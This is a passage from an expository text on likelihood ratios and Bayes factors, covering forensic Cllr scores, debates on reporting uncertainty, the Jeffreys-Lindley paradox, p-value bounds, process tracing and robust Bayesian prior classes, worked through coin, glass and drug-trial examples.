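The mean cost is 0.25 in each group, so Cllr is 0.25. A method that always reported a likelihood ratio of 1 would have a cost of log<sub>2</sub>(2) = 1 for every pair, and so a Cllr of 1. A method with a Cllr above 1 therefore performs worse than one that gives no information.

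A person who starts from even odds and hears an LR of 100 reaches a probability of 100/101 that the fragments share a window. If the fragments do share one, the cost is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is small because the person was nearly certain of the truth. Someone nearly certain of a falsehood has a large cost. Changing the last LR in the table from 0.01 to 1,000 raises its cost from 0.01 to 9.97. Cllr rises to 1.90, although the other five LRs all point the right way. If the wrong LR had been 2 instead, Cllr would have been only 0.51.

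An examiner can't improve her expected score by overstating or understating the strength of her findings. Suppose the findings have a true likelihood ratio of 10, so they occur in ten same-window pairs for every different-window pair. If she reports 10, the penalties for those eleven pairs total 4.8. If she reports 100, they total 6.8, and if she reports 3, they total 6.2. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

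### Losses from discrimination and from calibration

A method can lose points because it fails to give same-window pairs higher LRs than different-window pairs (poor discrimination) or because its LRs are the wrong size. To separate the two losses, analysts keep the method's ordering of the cases and replace its LRs with the best values that ordering allows, usually with the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm.

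In the six comparisons with the error, the different-window pairs have LRs of 0.1, 0.5 and 1,000, and the same-window pairs have LRs of 2, 10 and 100. Same-window pairs should become more common as the LR rises, but the pair at 1,000 breaks that pattern, so the algorithm pools the top four. That group contains all three same-window pairs and one of the three different-window pairs, so its LR is 3. The bottom two get an LR of 0 because no same-window pair ranked that low. With these values, Cllr is 0.54, which is the loss from discrimination. The remaining 1.36 of the original 1.90 is the loss from calibration.

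Methods differ greatly in how much of their loss comes from poor discrimination and how much from poor calibration. In van Lierop and colleagues' review, one method for telling genuine signatures from forgeries had a Cllr of 0.655 on Italian signatures, but only 0.021 of that came from discrimination. The method ranked the signatures almost perfectly but gave them badly wrong likelihood ratios, which recalibration could largely fix. Two speaker-recognition methods tested on the same recordings scored 0.449 and 0.674. Discrimination accounted for 0.148 of the first score and 0.658 of the second, so recalibration would help the first method a great deal and the second hardly at all.

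*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns that neither calibration loss nor discrimination loss alone shows how good a set of LRs is. A method that always reports an LR of 1 has no calibration loss, and a method that ranks the pairs correctly has no discrimination loss, even if its LRs are absurd. The split is also unreliable in small tests. In the original six comparisons, every same-window pair ranks above every different-window pair, so the algorithm would assign LRs of infinity and zero and attribute the whole 0.25 to calibration loss.

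Cllr assumes even prior odds, and a method that does well at even odds may do badly at others. A method for glass in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) had a Cllr of 0.0225. Calibration error made up about 30% of that, compared with about 70% for an earlier method trained on comparable glass. But when the prior odds were 1 to 1,000 or lower, the newer method did worse than always reporting an LR of 1. At those odds, different-source pairs outnumber same-source pairs by at least a thousand to one, so even rare overstatements among them can outweigh the method's correct results. To see where the errors lie, analysts also draw Tippett plots, which show the share of same-source pairs and of different-source pairs with an LR above any given value.

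### What forensic methods score

To find out what counts as a good Cllr, Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications from 2006 to 2022 on automated or partly automated methods. Of these, 80 reported a Cllr. The share varied by field, from about 93% of publications on speaker recognition to 81% of those on glass, paint and similar materials, half of those on fingermarks and none of those on DNA. The number of publications grew over the period, but the share that reported a Cllr did not.

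Typical Cllr values were mostly below 0.4 for materials, around 0.6 for signatures, and anywhere from 0 to 1 for speaker recognition. The choice of test data may matter more than the choice of method. One publication on face comparison gave results for proficiency tests from seven years. Cllr ranged from 0.12 on the 2011 test to 1.66 on the 2020 test, and was above 1 on three of the seven tests. Van Lierop and colleagues concluded that they still couldn't say what a good value is, and called for public benchmark datasets on which everyone would test their methods.

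The gap in DNA is surprising, since DNA analysts have long used LRs. One reason may be that a clean single-source profile separates people so well that Cllr is close to 0 for any sensible method, which makes it useless for comparing them. That reason doesn't apply to mixed or unusual profiles. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) uses cross-entropy, which Cllr is based on, to compare methods for Y-chromosome profiles that are missing from the database. Men pass these profiles to their sons almost unchanged, so examiners can't multiply probabilities across loci as they do for ordinary DNA.

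Cllr also gives equal weight to misleading evidence for and against the defendant. Van Lierop and colleagues note that it is debatable whether this is appropriate in a forensic setting.

### Two models and one fragment

A method can do well on such tests and still leave doubt about a particular LR. Suppose a fragment on a suspect's jacket matches a broken window, and a match was practically certain if the fragment came from that window. The LR is then 1 divided by the probability that a fragment from some other window would match. The laboratory has measured 300 windows, and none match. One statistical model of how glass varies implies that 1 window in 200 would match, which gives an LR of 200, while another implies 1 in 5,000, which gives an LR of 5,000.

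Both models are defensible. A sample of 300 windows has a 22% chance of containing no match if the true proportion is 1 in 200, and a 94% chance if it is 1 in 5,000. The two models could also have nearly identical Cllrs, because they may give similar likelihood ratios for common glass and this type is too rare to affect the average much.

### Exploring the assumptions

Lund and Iyer think the expert should show how much the likelihood ratio could vary. They see it as a measurement that the expert makes on the juror's behalf, and measurements need a statement of uncertainty. Listing the assumptions isn't enough, because a juror can't tell from the list what ratio other reasonable assumptions would have given.

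Lund and Iyer worked through a textbook example using the refractive index of glass, a measure of how much the glass bends light. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires one distribution for how the index varies within a window and another for how it varies between windows. They had measurements from 49 places on a single window and figures for 2,269 pieces of float glass. They counted a distribution as plausible if it passed a standard test of fit to these data. Textbooks usually use a normal curve for the within-window distribution, but many other shapes also passed.

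They then arranged the possible assumptions in a lattice, from the most permissive at the top ("any continuous distribution") to the most restrictive at the bottom ("a normal distribution with a known spread"). Each assumption in between, such as a symmetric curve with one peak, is a special case of those it connects to above. For some of these assumptions, they calculated the lowest and highest LR they could find. The ranges form what they call an uncertainty pyramid, which widens as the assumptions loosen. In the glass example, the assumptions had a substantial effect on the LR. Lund and Iyer tried only a small share of the plausible distributions, and they kept the shape and spread the same for every window, so the full range would be wider.

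For the fragment on the jacket, this approach would give a range at least as wide as 200 to 5,000, the values from two models that somebody happened to try. The 300 windows are just about compatible with a proportion of 1 in 100, which would leave a 5% chance of no match, and are easily compatible with 1 in a million. The measurements alone therefore support an LR of at least 100, with no upper limit. Any upper limit depends on the criterion for a plausible model, and people will disagree about the criterion as they did about the model. Lund and Iyer insist that an analyst who has set a criterion must include every distribution that meets it, and they included one with an artificial jump at the measured value to make the point. They leave policymakers to decide how narrow a range must be before a court can rely on the LR.

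### The reply from Gittelson and colleagues

Gittelson and colleagues, who accused Lund and Iyer of attacking a straw man, also deny that an LR is a measurement with a true value. They say the expert's LR describes what the expert knows, and the juror's what the juror knows. They agree that testing the effect of different assumptions is good practice, but say forensic scientists already do it. They argue that the choice of model for one dataset is often a small part of the variation, and that other decisions, such as which population to use, also matter. They settle the choice of population through the propositions, ideally after discussion with the prosecution and defence.

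They also say that evaluating evidence is about orders of magnitude, not decimal places, and that the expert should give the court her LR and its basis. They worry more that courts will respond to the criticism by going back to statements such as "the glass came from this window", which depend on the same judgements but hide them. An argument based on Lund and Iyer's paper came up in an Australian case 11 days after publication.

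The fear is reasonable, but the reply doesn't work well for the fragment. The two LRs differ by a factor of 25, and both models describe the same population, so discussing the propositions won't show which model to use. If the examiner reports 5,000 and explains her model clearly, a lawyer can question it but can't know that another reasonable model gives 200. A defence expert might find out, if the defendant can afford one. Reporting the LR with its basis is adequate only if the basis includes the results from the other models she tried.

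### One number, because a probability already expresses doubt

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues go further in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* and argue that an interval around an LR is a mistake. They take a probability to be one person's degree of belief. Suppose you could win the same prize either if it rains tomorrow or by lottery. Your probability of rain is the lottery's chance of winning at which you would have no preference between the two. That is a single number, and so is an LR, which is a ratio of two such probabilities. An interval does make sense for a population proportion, which exists whether or not anyone knows it.

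Taroni and colleagues show how to include uncertainty about the proportion in the LR. Suppose two people in a sample of 1,000 have the DNA type found in a stain, and so does the suspect. If the expert began by treating every possible proportion as equally likely, the formula gives a probability of 4/1,003 that another person would match, and an LR of about 250. The true proportion has a 95% probability of being between 0.11% and 0.87%, which corresponds to LRs from about 920 down to 115. Taroni and colleagues would report 250, because the calculation has already averaged over every possible proportion. In *Rejoinder* (2016) they repeat that the denominator of the LR itself expresses the uncertainty.

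Opponents sometimes point out that the same method gives a different LR when trained on different data. Biedermann (2016) replies that a probability fully describes what a person knows at a given time, and that people naturally update it when they get new data. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken defend the same view of probability in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, a response to a 2026 paper, and add that a shortage of frequency data is no obstacle to it.

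For the glass fragment, an examiner who finds the two models equally credible should average the probabilities, not the LRs. The mean of 1/200 and 1/5,000 is 0.0026, which gives an LR of 385. Averaging 200 and 5,000 would give 2,600, nearly seven times as large. But 385 depends on her even split. She would report about 220 if she put 90% of her belief in the 1-in-200 model, and about 1,470 if she put 10% in it. A juror has no particular reason to share any of these beliefs.

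*Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, calls their arguments choices or opinions presented as logic, and contends that a single number deprives the courts of information they need to judge how reliable the evidence is. The glass example supports this. A second examiner might also report 385, because a survey of 100,000 windows found about 260 that matched. Taroni and colleagues are right that the two reports should change the odds of guilt equally for a juror who accepts both examiners' beliefs. But if the first examiner measured another 1,000 windows, her LR would rise to about 4,200 if none matched and fall to about 200 if five did, while the second examiner's LR would barely move. A defence lawyer who hears only "385" can't tell which examiner reported it, or whether to ask for more tests.

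Taroni and colleagues also object that nobody knows how to multiply prior odds by an interval. A reader can multiply them by each end.

| Prior odds | LR = 200 | LR = 385 | LR = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 95% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 100 | 67% | 79% | 98% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 17% | 28% | 83% |

Readers with prior odds of 1 to 10 can ignore the dispute between the models, because under either one they end up more than 95% sure that the fragment came from the window. For readers with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, whether it probably came from the window depends on the model. The same calculation works for a range of priors. The most useful report would therefore give 385 as the examiner's own LR, along with the 200 and 5,000 from the two models she considers equally credible.

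### Reporting a lower bound

Some forensic scientists prefer to report only a cautious figure, to avoid overstating the case against a defendant. British DNA examiners come close to this by allowing for shared ancestry and capping the ratio they report at one billion. For the fragment, the cautious figure is 200. Reporting only that figure spares the court an argument about models, and the evidence is at least that strong if both models are reasonable.

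Taroni and colleagues call a lower bound arbitrary, since it amounts to picking an improbable value for the proportion. In the glass example, even 200 is not the lowest defensible figure, because the 300 windows are just about compatible with an LR of 100. The examiner can reduce the arbitrariness by stating her rule, for instance that she used the largest proportion that would leave at least a 5% chance of finding no match.

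Deliberate caution also makes a method miscalibrated, because findings labelled 200 will on average be stronger evidence than that. The understatement grows when readers combine evidence. If five independent findings each had a best LR of 385 and a reported bound of 200, a court that multiplied the bounds would get a figure 26 times too low. When the evidence favours the suspect, the lowest figure is the bolder claim. For example, if two models gave LRs of 0.2 and 0.005, reporting 0.005 would be bolder than reporting 0.2. An examiner who reports a bound should say that it is one, and give her best LR alongside it.

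## When a Bayes factor contains a prior of its own

James's ratio of 2.5 for four heads and a tail assumes that an unfair coin lands heads 75% of the time. If he knows only that the coin may be biased, his hypothesis is composite, because it doesn't specify the chance of heads. His sequence has a probability of 0.082 if the chance of heads is 80%, and 0.0013 if it is 20%. To get a single probability of the sequence given a biased coin, he has to average its probability over every possible chance of heads and decide how much weight each one gets. Statisticians call this weighted average a marginal likelihood, and a likelihood ratio that contains one is a Bayes factor.

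| What James assumes about a biased coin | Probability of his sequence | Bayes factor against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| It lands heads 75% of the time | 0.079 | 2.5 |
| Every chance of heads from 50% to 100% is equally probable | 0.059 | 1.9 |
| Every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally probable | 0.033 | 1.07 |

The weights are James's prior distribution over how biased a biased coin would be. Someone who hears "1.9" can still apply their own prior odds that the coin is biased, but they can't replace James's weights, because he has already used them to calculate the 1.9.

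### One trial and three priors

The prior inside a Bayes factor can decide which hypothesis the evidence favours. Suppose 100 people take a drug, and their blood pressure falls by 2 mmHg on average. Individual changes have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 mmHg, so the average has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 mmHg, and the result lies z = 2 standard errors from zero. The null hypothesis is that the drug's true average effect is exactly zero. Under the alternative the effect is something else, and the trial's statistician gives it a normal prior, a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor for the null is then

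BF<sub>01</sub> = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)), where r = nτ²/σ²

and n is the number of people. If the null is true, z varies from trial to trial with a variance of 1. Under the alternative the true effect varies too, which raises the variance to 1 + r. The Bayes factor is the height of the null's bell curve at the observed z, divided by the height of the alternative's.

| Prior width τ | r | BF<sub>01</sub> at z = 2 | Probability of no effect, from even odds |
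|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mmHg | 1 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 10 mmHg | 100 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100 mmHg | 10,000 | 13.5 | 93% |

The trial favours an effect by about 2 to 1 with the narrowest prior and favours no effect by 13.5 to 1 with the widest. If τ is 100 mmHg, most effects under the alternative are enormous, and a trial of this size would usually estimate them to be dozens of standard errors from zero, so a result only 2 standard errors away would be unusual. No doctor would defend that prior, but a statistician who wants to seem neutral may choose a very wide one because it appears to favour no particular effect.

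### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

r also grows with the size of the trial. If τ stays at 10 mmHg and the trial enrols 10,000 people, the standard error shrinks to 0.1 mmHg. An average fall of only 0.2 mmHg then gives z = 2, and the Bayes factor favours no effect by 13.5 to 1. Most scientists would report this trial with a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the null is true. The p-value is 0.046 for both trials, so a conventional test at the 5% level rejects the null each time.

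Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys, who mentioned it in 1939, and Dennis Lindley, who drew attention to it in 1957. The p-value depends only on z, but the Bayes factor also depends on the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) explains that, at any given z, a large enough sample can therefore make the Bayes factor favour the null by any amount. Widening the prior has the same effect. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that if the prior's variance is infinite, the Bayes factor selects the null whatever the data. For that reason, *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats the paradox partly as a warning about testing with improper priors, which spread their weight evenly over an unlimited range.

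The larger trial's result looks less strange in mmHg, because a fall of 0.2 is much closer to zero than to the effects of around 10 that the statistician expected if the drug worked. A colleague who expected effects of around 0.2 would set τ at 0.2 and find that the same trial favours an effect by 2.2 to 1.

Part of the difficulty comes from testing a null of exactly zero. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) defends such nulls as a useful approximation for many hypotheses in particle physics. But few drugs have an effect of exactly zero, and "no effect" usually means a negligible one. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, report that an exact zero can stand in for a small interval if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error either side. That limit is 0.25 mmHg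 in the small trial and 0.025 mmHg in the large one. If doctors regard any effect under 0.5 mmHg as negligible, the statistician of the large trial should test that interval instead. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) points out that an interval null avoids the paradox, since one prior can then cover both hypotheses.

The paradox also disappears if the question is whether the drug lowers blood pressure or raises it. With the three priors in the table, the small trial favours "lowers" by 12, 42 and 43 to 1. Widening the prior further leaves the ratio at 43, the same as the odds calculated from the one-sided p-value of 0.023.

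### The prior's width in a study of AI and conspiracy beliefs

Some researchers now publish their Bayes factors under several priors. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with an AI model reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief from 0 to 100 and then talked to a model that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on average in the standard version. Seven other versions each changed one feature, for example by having the model inform without trying to persuade, or persuade without using facts.

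In the version where the model only informed, the reduction differed from the standard version's by an estimated 0.55 points, with a 95% credible interval from −3.7 to 4.9. The main analysis gave each difference a normal prior with a standard deviation of 20 points and found a Bayes factor of 9.1 in favor of no difference. The supplement repeats the calculation with half and double that standard deviation.

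| Version | What the factor favours | Width 10 | Width 20 | Width 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform, don't persuade | No difference | 4.56 | 9.11 | 17.70 |
| Shorter replies | No difference | 2.11 | 4.33 | 8.53 |
| Participants told of the persuasive aim | No difference | 3.52 | 6.47 | 13.37 |
| No facts | A difference | 38.5 | 11.4 | 9.33 |

Doubling the prior's width roughly doubles each Bayes factor in favor of no difference. Costello and colleagues calculate the factor by dividing the height of the posterior curve at zero by the height of the prior curve there. A prior twice as wide is half as high at zero, but the posterior depends mostly on the data, so the ratio roughly doubles. With a standard error of about 2.2 points, the blood-pressure formula gives 4.5, 8.8 and 17.6 for the inform-only version, close to the published figures.

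For the no-facts version, the formula gives about 39, 24 and 13, so the published 11.4 is probably too low. That posterior is centred more than three standard deviations from zero, so software that estimates its height at zero from random draws has few draws there to use.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the pattern does not depend on the prior's width, because the Bayes factors for all six versions that kept the facts favour no difference at every width. They are right about the direction, but the strength of the evidence varies fourfold across widths, and a width of 20 is large. That prior implies a 59% probability that a version differs from the standard one by more than 10.9 points, which is the standard version's entire effect. Someone who expected differences of around 5 points would get a Bayes factor of only about 2.4 for the inform-only version. The credible interval hardly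 depends on the prior, and it shows that a difference of 4 points either way remains possible.

Changing a variable's units can change the prior, even if the prior's width stays the same number. The same researchers tested whether the AI's effect depended on how many of a person's friends and family shared the belief, which participants rated on a slider from 0 to 100. With a prior of width 20, the Bayes factor for such a dependence was 0.005 when they expressed it per point on the slider and 0.15 when they expressed it per standard deviation, about 27 points. Per slider point, that prior allows for an effect that changes by 2,000 points from one end of the slider to the other, on a belief scale that stops at 100. Almost any dependence is close to zero by comparison, so the Bayes factor for no dependence rises from about 7 to 200.

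### The most that any prior could give

Reporting several widths helps only if one of them suits the reader. Another approach is to find the prior that makes the evidence against the fair coin look strongest. James's four heads and a tail are most probable if the chance of heads is 80%, and they are then 2.6 times as probable as with a fair coin. Any other prior averages in chances of heads that make the tosses less probable, so they can't favour a biased coin by more than 2.6 to 1. The Bayes factor for the fair coin is therefore at least 1/2.6, or 0.38, which is called the minimum Bayes factor.

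For a normal mean, the prior that most favours an effect puts all its weight on the observed average. The likelihood of the null relative to that value is exp(−z²/2), so no prior can give a smaller Bayes factor for the null. At z = 2 this bound is 0.135, so the Bayes factor for an effect is at most 7.4. The bound goes back to *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963).

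Nobody could hold such a prior before seeing the data, just as James could not have named his exact sequence before tossing the coin. The bound is useful when even this hypothesis gives only a modest Bayes factor, but it is often too loose to support a conclusion.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger derived a tighter bound from the p-value alone. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. If it is false and the test is any good, small p-values should be more common than large ones. They describe that tendency with a family of curves, ξp<sup>ξ−1</sup>, in which ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ means more very small p-values. The curve is highest at an observed p when ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting that value gives

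BF<sub>01</sub> ≥ −e p ln p

for any p below 1/e, about 0.37. At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.407, so the evidence against the null is at most about 2.5 to 1. At p = 0.005 it is 0.072, or at most about 14 to 1.

| Priors allowed under the alternative | Most evidence against the null, p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Any prior at all | 6.8 to 1 | 51 to 1 |
| Any prior symmetric about zero | 3.4 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
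| The −e p ln p bound | 2.5 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Any normal prior centred on zero | 2.1 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The −e p ln p bound therefore does not hold for every prior. Sellke and colleagues found that it is close to the bound for priors that are symmetric about zero and have a single peak there, a class that some statisticians say contains every sensible objective prior. The −e p ln p bound also assumes a precise null and a p-value that is uniformly distributed when the null is true.

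The limits are low because a p-value near 0.05 is not very common even when a drug works. A useless drug produces a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. According to Sellke and colleagues, drugs that work produce one in at most 3.7% of trials, whatever the size of their effects. If the effects are large, such a p-value is rarer than for a useless drug, because most trials give a much smaller one. So if half of all the drugs under test do nothing, at least 23% of the trials with p near 0.05 are of useless drugs, and typically close to half are. Near p = 0.01, at least 7% are, and typically about 15%.

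This refutes the common reading of p = 0.05 as a 5% probability that the null is true. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) had already shown that the evidence against a precise null can differ from the p-value by an order of magnitude. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) reported lower limits much larger than the p-value for both normal and binomial data.

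### What a bound establishes

A bound gives only the maximum evidence for an effect. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 10 on an effect and accepts the assumptions behind −e p ln p can reach a probability of at most 20% after p = 0.05 and at most 58% after p = 0.005, but may end up much lower. In the small blood-pressure trial, p was 0.046, yet the statistician with τ = 10 found that the data slightly favoured no effect. Evidence for the null has no such limit, because a wider prior can always increase it.

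Reporting "2.5 to 1 against the null" as the result of a trial with p = 0.05 is therefore a mistake. Sellke and colleagues say that their formula is biased against the null, and they recommend it mainly for checking whether data fit a model when the researcher has no particular alternative in mind. If the alternative is specified, they prefer a full Bayes factor with a conventional prior or a related frequentist method. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) gives a formula that converts the p-value into an approximation of such a Bayes factor instead of a bound, but the result is valid only for readers who accept the conventional prior.

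Multiplying the bounds from several studies is worse. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula is not a valid e-calibrator, which is a rule for turning p-values into numbers that average no more than 1 when the null is true. Each bound is the largest possible evidence against the null, which is never below 1 because some alternative always fits the data at least as well as the null does. A study with a disappointing result therefore leaves the product unchanged instead of lowering it. Fifty trials of a drug that does nothing would typically produce a product of around 1,000 to 1 in the drug's favour.

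Astronomers who study planets around other stars have made a different error by using the bound in reverse to convert Bayes factors into p-values. At p = 0.003, about 3 sigma (three standard errors), the bound is 21 to 1, so an influential 2013 paper reported a Bayes factor of 21 as "at least" 3 sigma. *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (2025) argues that it should have said "at most". *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) rejects both the conversion and that correction. The bound requires a test that already has a p-value, and a Bayes factor between two models comes with no such test, so the conversion yields "a non-bound on a meaningless number". The second criticism is stronger, because if the bound did apply, a factor of 21 would require p to be 0.003 or less, and "at least" would be correct.

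### A range for case studies in political science

Historians and political scientists often have no p-value. In process tracing, a researcher explains a single event by checking documents and interviews against competing explanations. Some advocates of Bayesian process tracing ask the researcher to give each piece of evidence a strength in decibels, which are equivalent to Turing's decibans. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) use an invented example to show how much the conclusion depends on those strengths.

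A researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about how an authoritarian leader came to power. Nine, including a secret memo, suggest that elites helped him in order to keep the left out, and three suggest that weak institutions failed to stop him. If she treats the memo as 50 to 1 evidence and every other item as 5 to 1 for the side it favours, the Bayes factor for the elite explanation is 156,250. A colleague who puts the memo at 2 to 1 and the others at 1.5 to 1 gets about 15.

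López and colleagues use only the count the two agree on, nine against three. They let θ be the share that points to elites among all the evidence the researcher could have found. Her hypothesis is that θ is above one half, and the rival is that it is one half or less. Both hypotheses are composite, so the probability of the count has to be averaged over the values of θ that each one allows. With equal weight on every value, nine out of twelve has a probability of 0.147 under her hypothesis and 0.0071 under the rival, which gives a Bayes factor of 20.7.

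In the worst case for the researcher, a critic chooses the weights for the rival. Among shares of one half or less, nine out of twelve is most probable at exactly one half, where its probability is 0.054. If the critic puts all the weight there, the factor drops to 2.7, the lowest value that any weights on the rival's shares can give. Edwards and colleagues' bound also puts the whole prior on the best-fitting value, but it gives an upper limit on how strongly the evidence favours the researcher. Here the same choice strengthens the rival, so it gives a lower limit.

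The critic doesn't get to choose the weights for the researcher's hypothesis. A critic who could would concentrate them near θ = 100%, where three contrary items are almost impossible, and so push any Bayes factor towards zero. López and colleagues propose that a researcher set the rival aside only if the equal-weights factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1.

The researchers applied the rule to six published studies. Two AI agents coded the evidence, one inclined to accept each author's framing and the other to resist it, and the counts include only items on which both agreed. The researchers then checked the coding by hand. The last column of the table shows how much easier favourable evidence would have to be to find than unfavourable evidence for the study to fail the rule.

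| Subject of the study | Items for and against | Equal weights | Worst case | Search bias that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Wikipedia became reliable | 12, 0 | 8,191 | 630 | 5.49 times |
| Mass killings in 1960s Indonesia | 14, 3 | 264 | 21.3 | 1.74 times |
| Latin American refugee laws | 11, 2 | 154 | 14.9 | 1.70 times |
| A Catholic party in Prussia | 8, 2 | 29.6 | 4.0 | 1.14 times |
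| Land reform in Scandinavia | 9, 3 | 20.7 | 2.7 | 1.01 times |
| Norwegian benefits reform | 7, 4 | 4.2 | 0.83 | Already fails |

The Bayes factors are 5 to 13 times smaller with the worst-case weights than with equal weights, but five of the six studies still pass. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the Scandinavian explanation ends with a probability of 84% under equal weights and 41% under the worst case, so the choice of weights determines whether that reader finds the explanation more likely than not.

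The Norwegian study passes only if extra weight is given to a letter stating that policymakers changed course because of the threat of court cases. Counting the letter as ten ordinary items raises the two factors to 277 and 20.5, and counting it as five gives 25 and 2.9. Either weight is enough, but the verdict then depends on a judgement about the strength of one document, and the counts were meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

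The worst case is also milder than its name suggests, because it keeps equal weights on the researcher's own hypothesis. For nine out of twelve, López and colleagues show that other reasonable weights on both hypotheses can lower the equal-weights factor of 20.7 to 7.4 or raise it to 28. At 7.4 the Scandinavian study would fail. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, but historical documents often share a source. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.02, the 20.7 falls to 13.8, and at 0.30 it falls to 2.2.

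## Conclusions that hold for a whole class of priors

A critic who chooses the weights for the rival explanation can cut the Bayes factor of the Scandinavian study from 20.7 to 2.7, but no lower. A reporter can find similar limits for the prior on the hypotheses themselves by picking a class of priors that covers what reasonable readers believe, then calculating the lowest and highest posterior that any prior in the class gives. A conclusion is prior-robust if it holds for every posterior in that range.

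When both hypotheses are precise, the class of priors is a range of probabilities for one of them. Suppose readers' priors on a hypothesis run from 1% to 20%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in its favour. The most sceptical reader starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 10 to 99, a posterior probability of 9%. The least sceptical starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 2.5 to 1, or 71%. The table shows how the range of posteriors changes with the likelihood ratio.

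| LR | Posterior from a 1% prior | Posterior from a 20% prior | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 43% | No, for every reader |
| 10 | 9% | 71% | Depends on the prior |
| 100 | 50.3% | 96% | Yes, for every reader |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% | Yes, for every reader |

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises every prior between 0 and 100%, so at a ratio of 10 the direction of the evidence is prior-robust. Whether the hypothesis is more likely than not still depends on the prior. A fair report would read: "This evidence is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. It should raise everyone's probability. Readers who began between 1% and 20% should now be between 9% and 71%, and those who began above about 9% should think the hypothesis more likely than not."

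The least sceptical reader's odds are about 25 times the most sceptical reader's, both before and after the evidence, whatever the LR. Strong evidence still brings their probabilities closer together, because odds of 10 to 1 and 250 to 1 are both close to certainty.

### A base prior that may be partly wrong

A single range is not enough if a hypothesis is composite, since readers may also disagree about how to spread their belief within it. The best-known class for this case starts from one base prior and assumes that it may be partly wrong. Every prior in the class gives the base prior a weight of 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to some other distribution, which can be anything at all. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. James Berger, who worked on the p-value bounds with Sellke, wrote the standard reviews of such methods. Peter Huber found the exact limits on the posterior in 1973,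 and Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, restate them:

lowest posterior for H = P / (1 + k × R<sub>rival</sub>)

highest posterior for H = (P + k × R<sub>H</sub>) / (1 + k × R<sub>H</sub>)

Here P is the posterior for the hypothesis H under the base prior, and k is ε/(1 − ε). R<sub>H</sub> is the probability of the data under the case within H that makes the data most probable, divided by the average probability of the data under the base prior. R<sub>rival</sub> is the same ratio for the cases outside H. The posterior for H is lowest when all the contaminating weight is on the best-fitting case outside H, and highest when it is all on the best-fitting case within H.

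Jane and James's coin has a base prior of 80% that it is fair and 20% that it lands heads 75% of the time. Between them they tossed eight heads and two tails. Their exact sequence has a probability of 0.00098 if the coin is fair and 0.00626 if it is the 75% coin, which averages to 0.00203 under the base prior. The posterior for "fair" is 38%. The best-fitting rival is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.00671. Dividing by that average gives an R<sub>rival</sub> of 3.30 and an R<sub>H</sub> of 0.48. With ε at 0.1, k is 1/9, and the posterior for "fair" ranges from 0.384/1.367, or 28%, to 0.438/1.053, or 42%.

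The conclusion "the coin is probably not fair" therefore holds for every prior in the class. It would fail for some prior in the class only if ε exceeded about 0.32, so a reader would have to take about a third of the weight off the base prior to reject it.

The range can be far wider when the data are surprising under the base prior. If the ten tosses had given one head and nine tails, the base prior would give a fair coin a posterior probability of 99.9%, because its only rival is a coin biased towards heads. But with ε at 0.1, the lowest posterior is 15%, since the contaminating weight can all go to a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Al-Labadi and Evans call this kind of mismatch a prior-data conflict. They show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict but may not be otherwise, and they recommend checking for one before reporting anything. Here the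 check would show that the reporter had left out a hypothesis.

### Other classes and how to justify one

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes several classes. In a total variation class, the probability of any event can differ from its base value by up to ε. In the simplest density ratio class, the odds between any two cases can differ from their base values by up to a fixed factor. A third kind, such as a fixed-quantile class, sets only the total probability of each of several intervals and leaves the distribution inside each one open. The table applies all of them to the eight heads and two tails. In the last row, "fair" means a chance of heads between 45% and 55%.

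| Class | Posterior for "fair" |
|---|---|
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | 28% to 42% |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 26% to 58% |
| Density ratio, factor of 2 | 24% to 56% |
| Fixed intervals: 80% on 45–55% heads, 20% on 55–100% heads | 23% to 100% |

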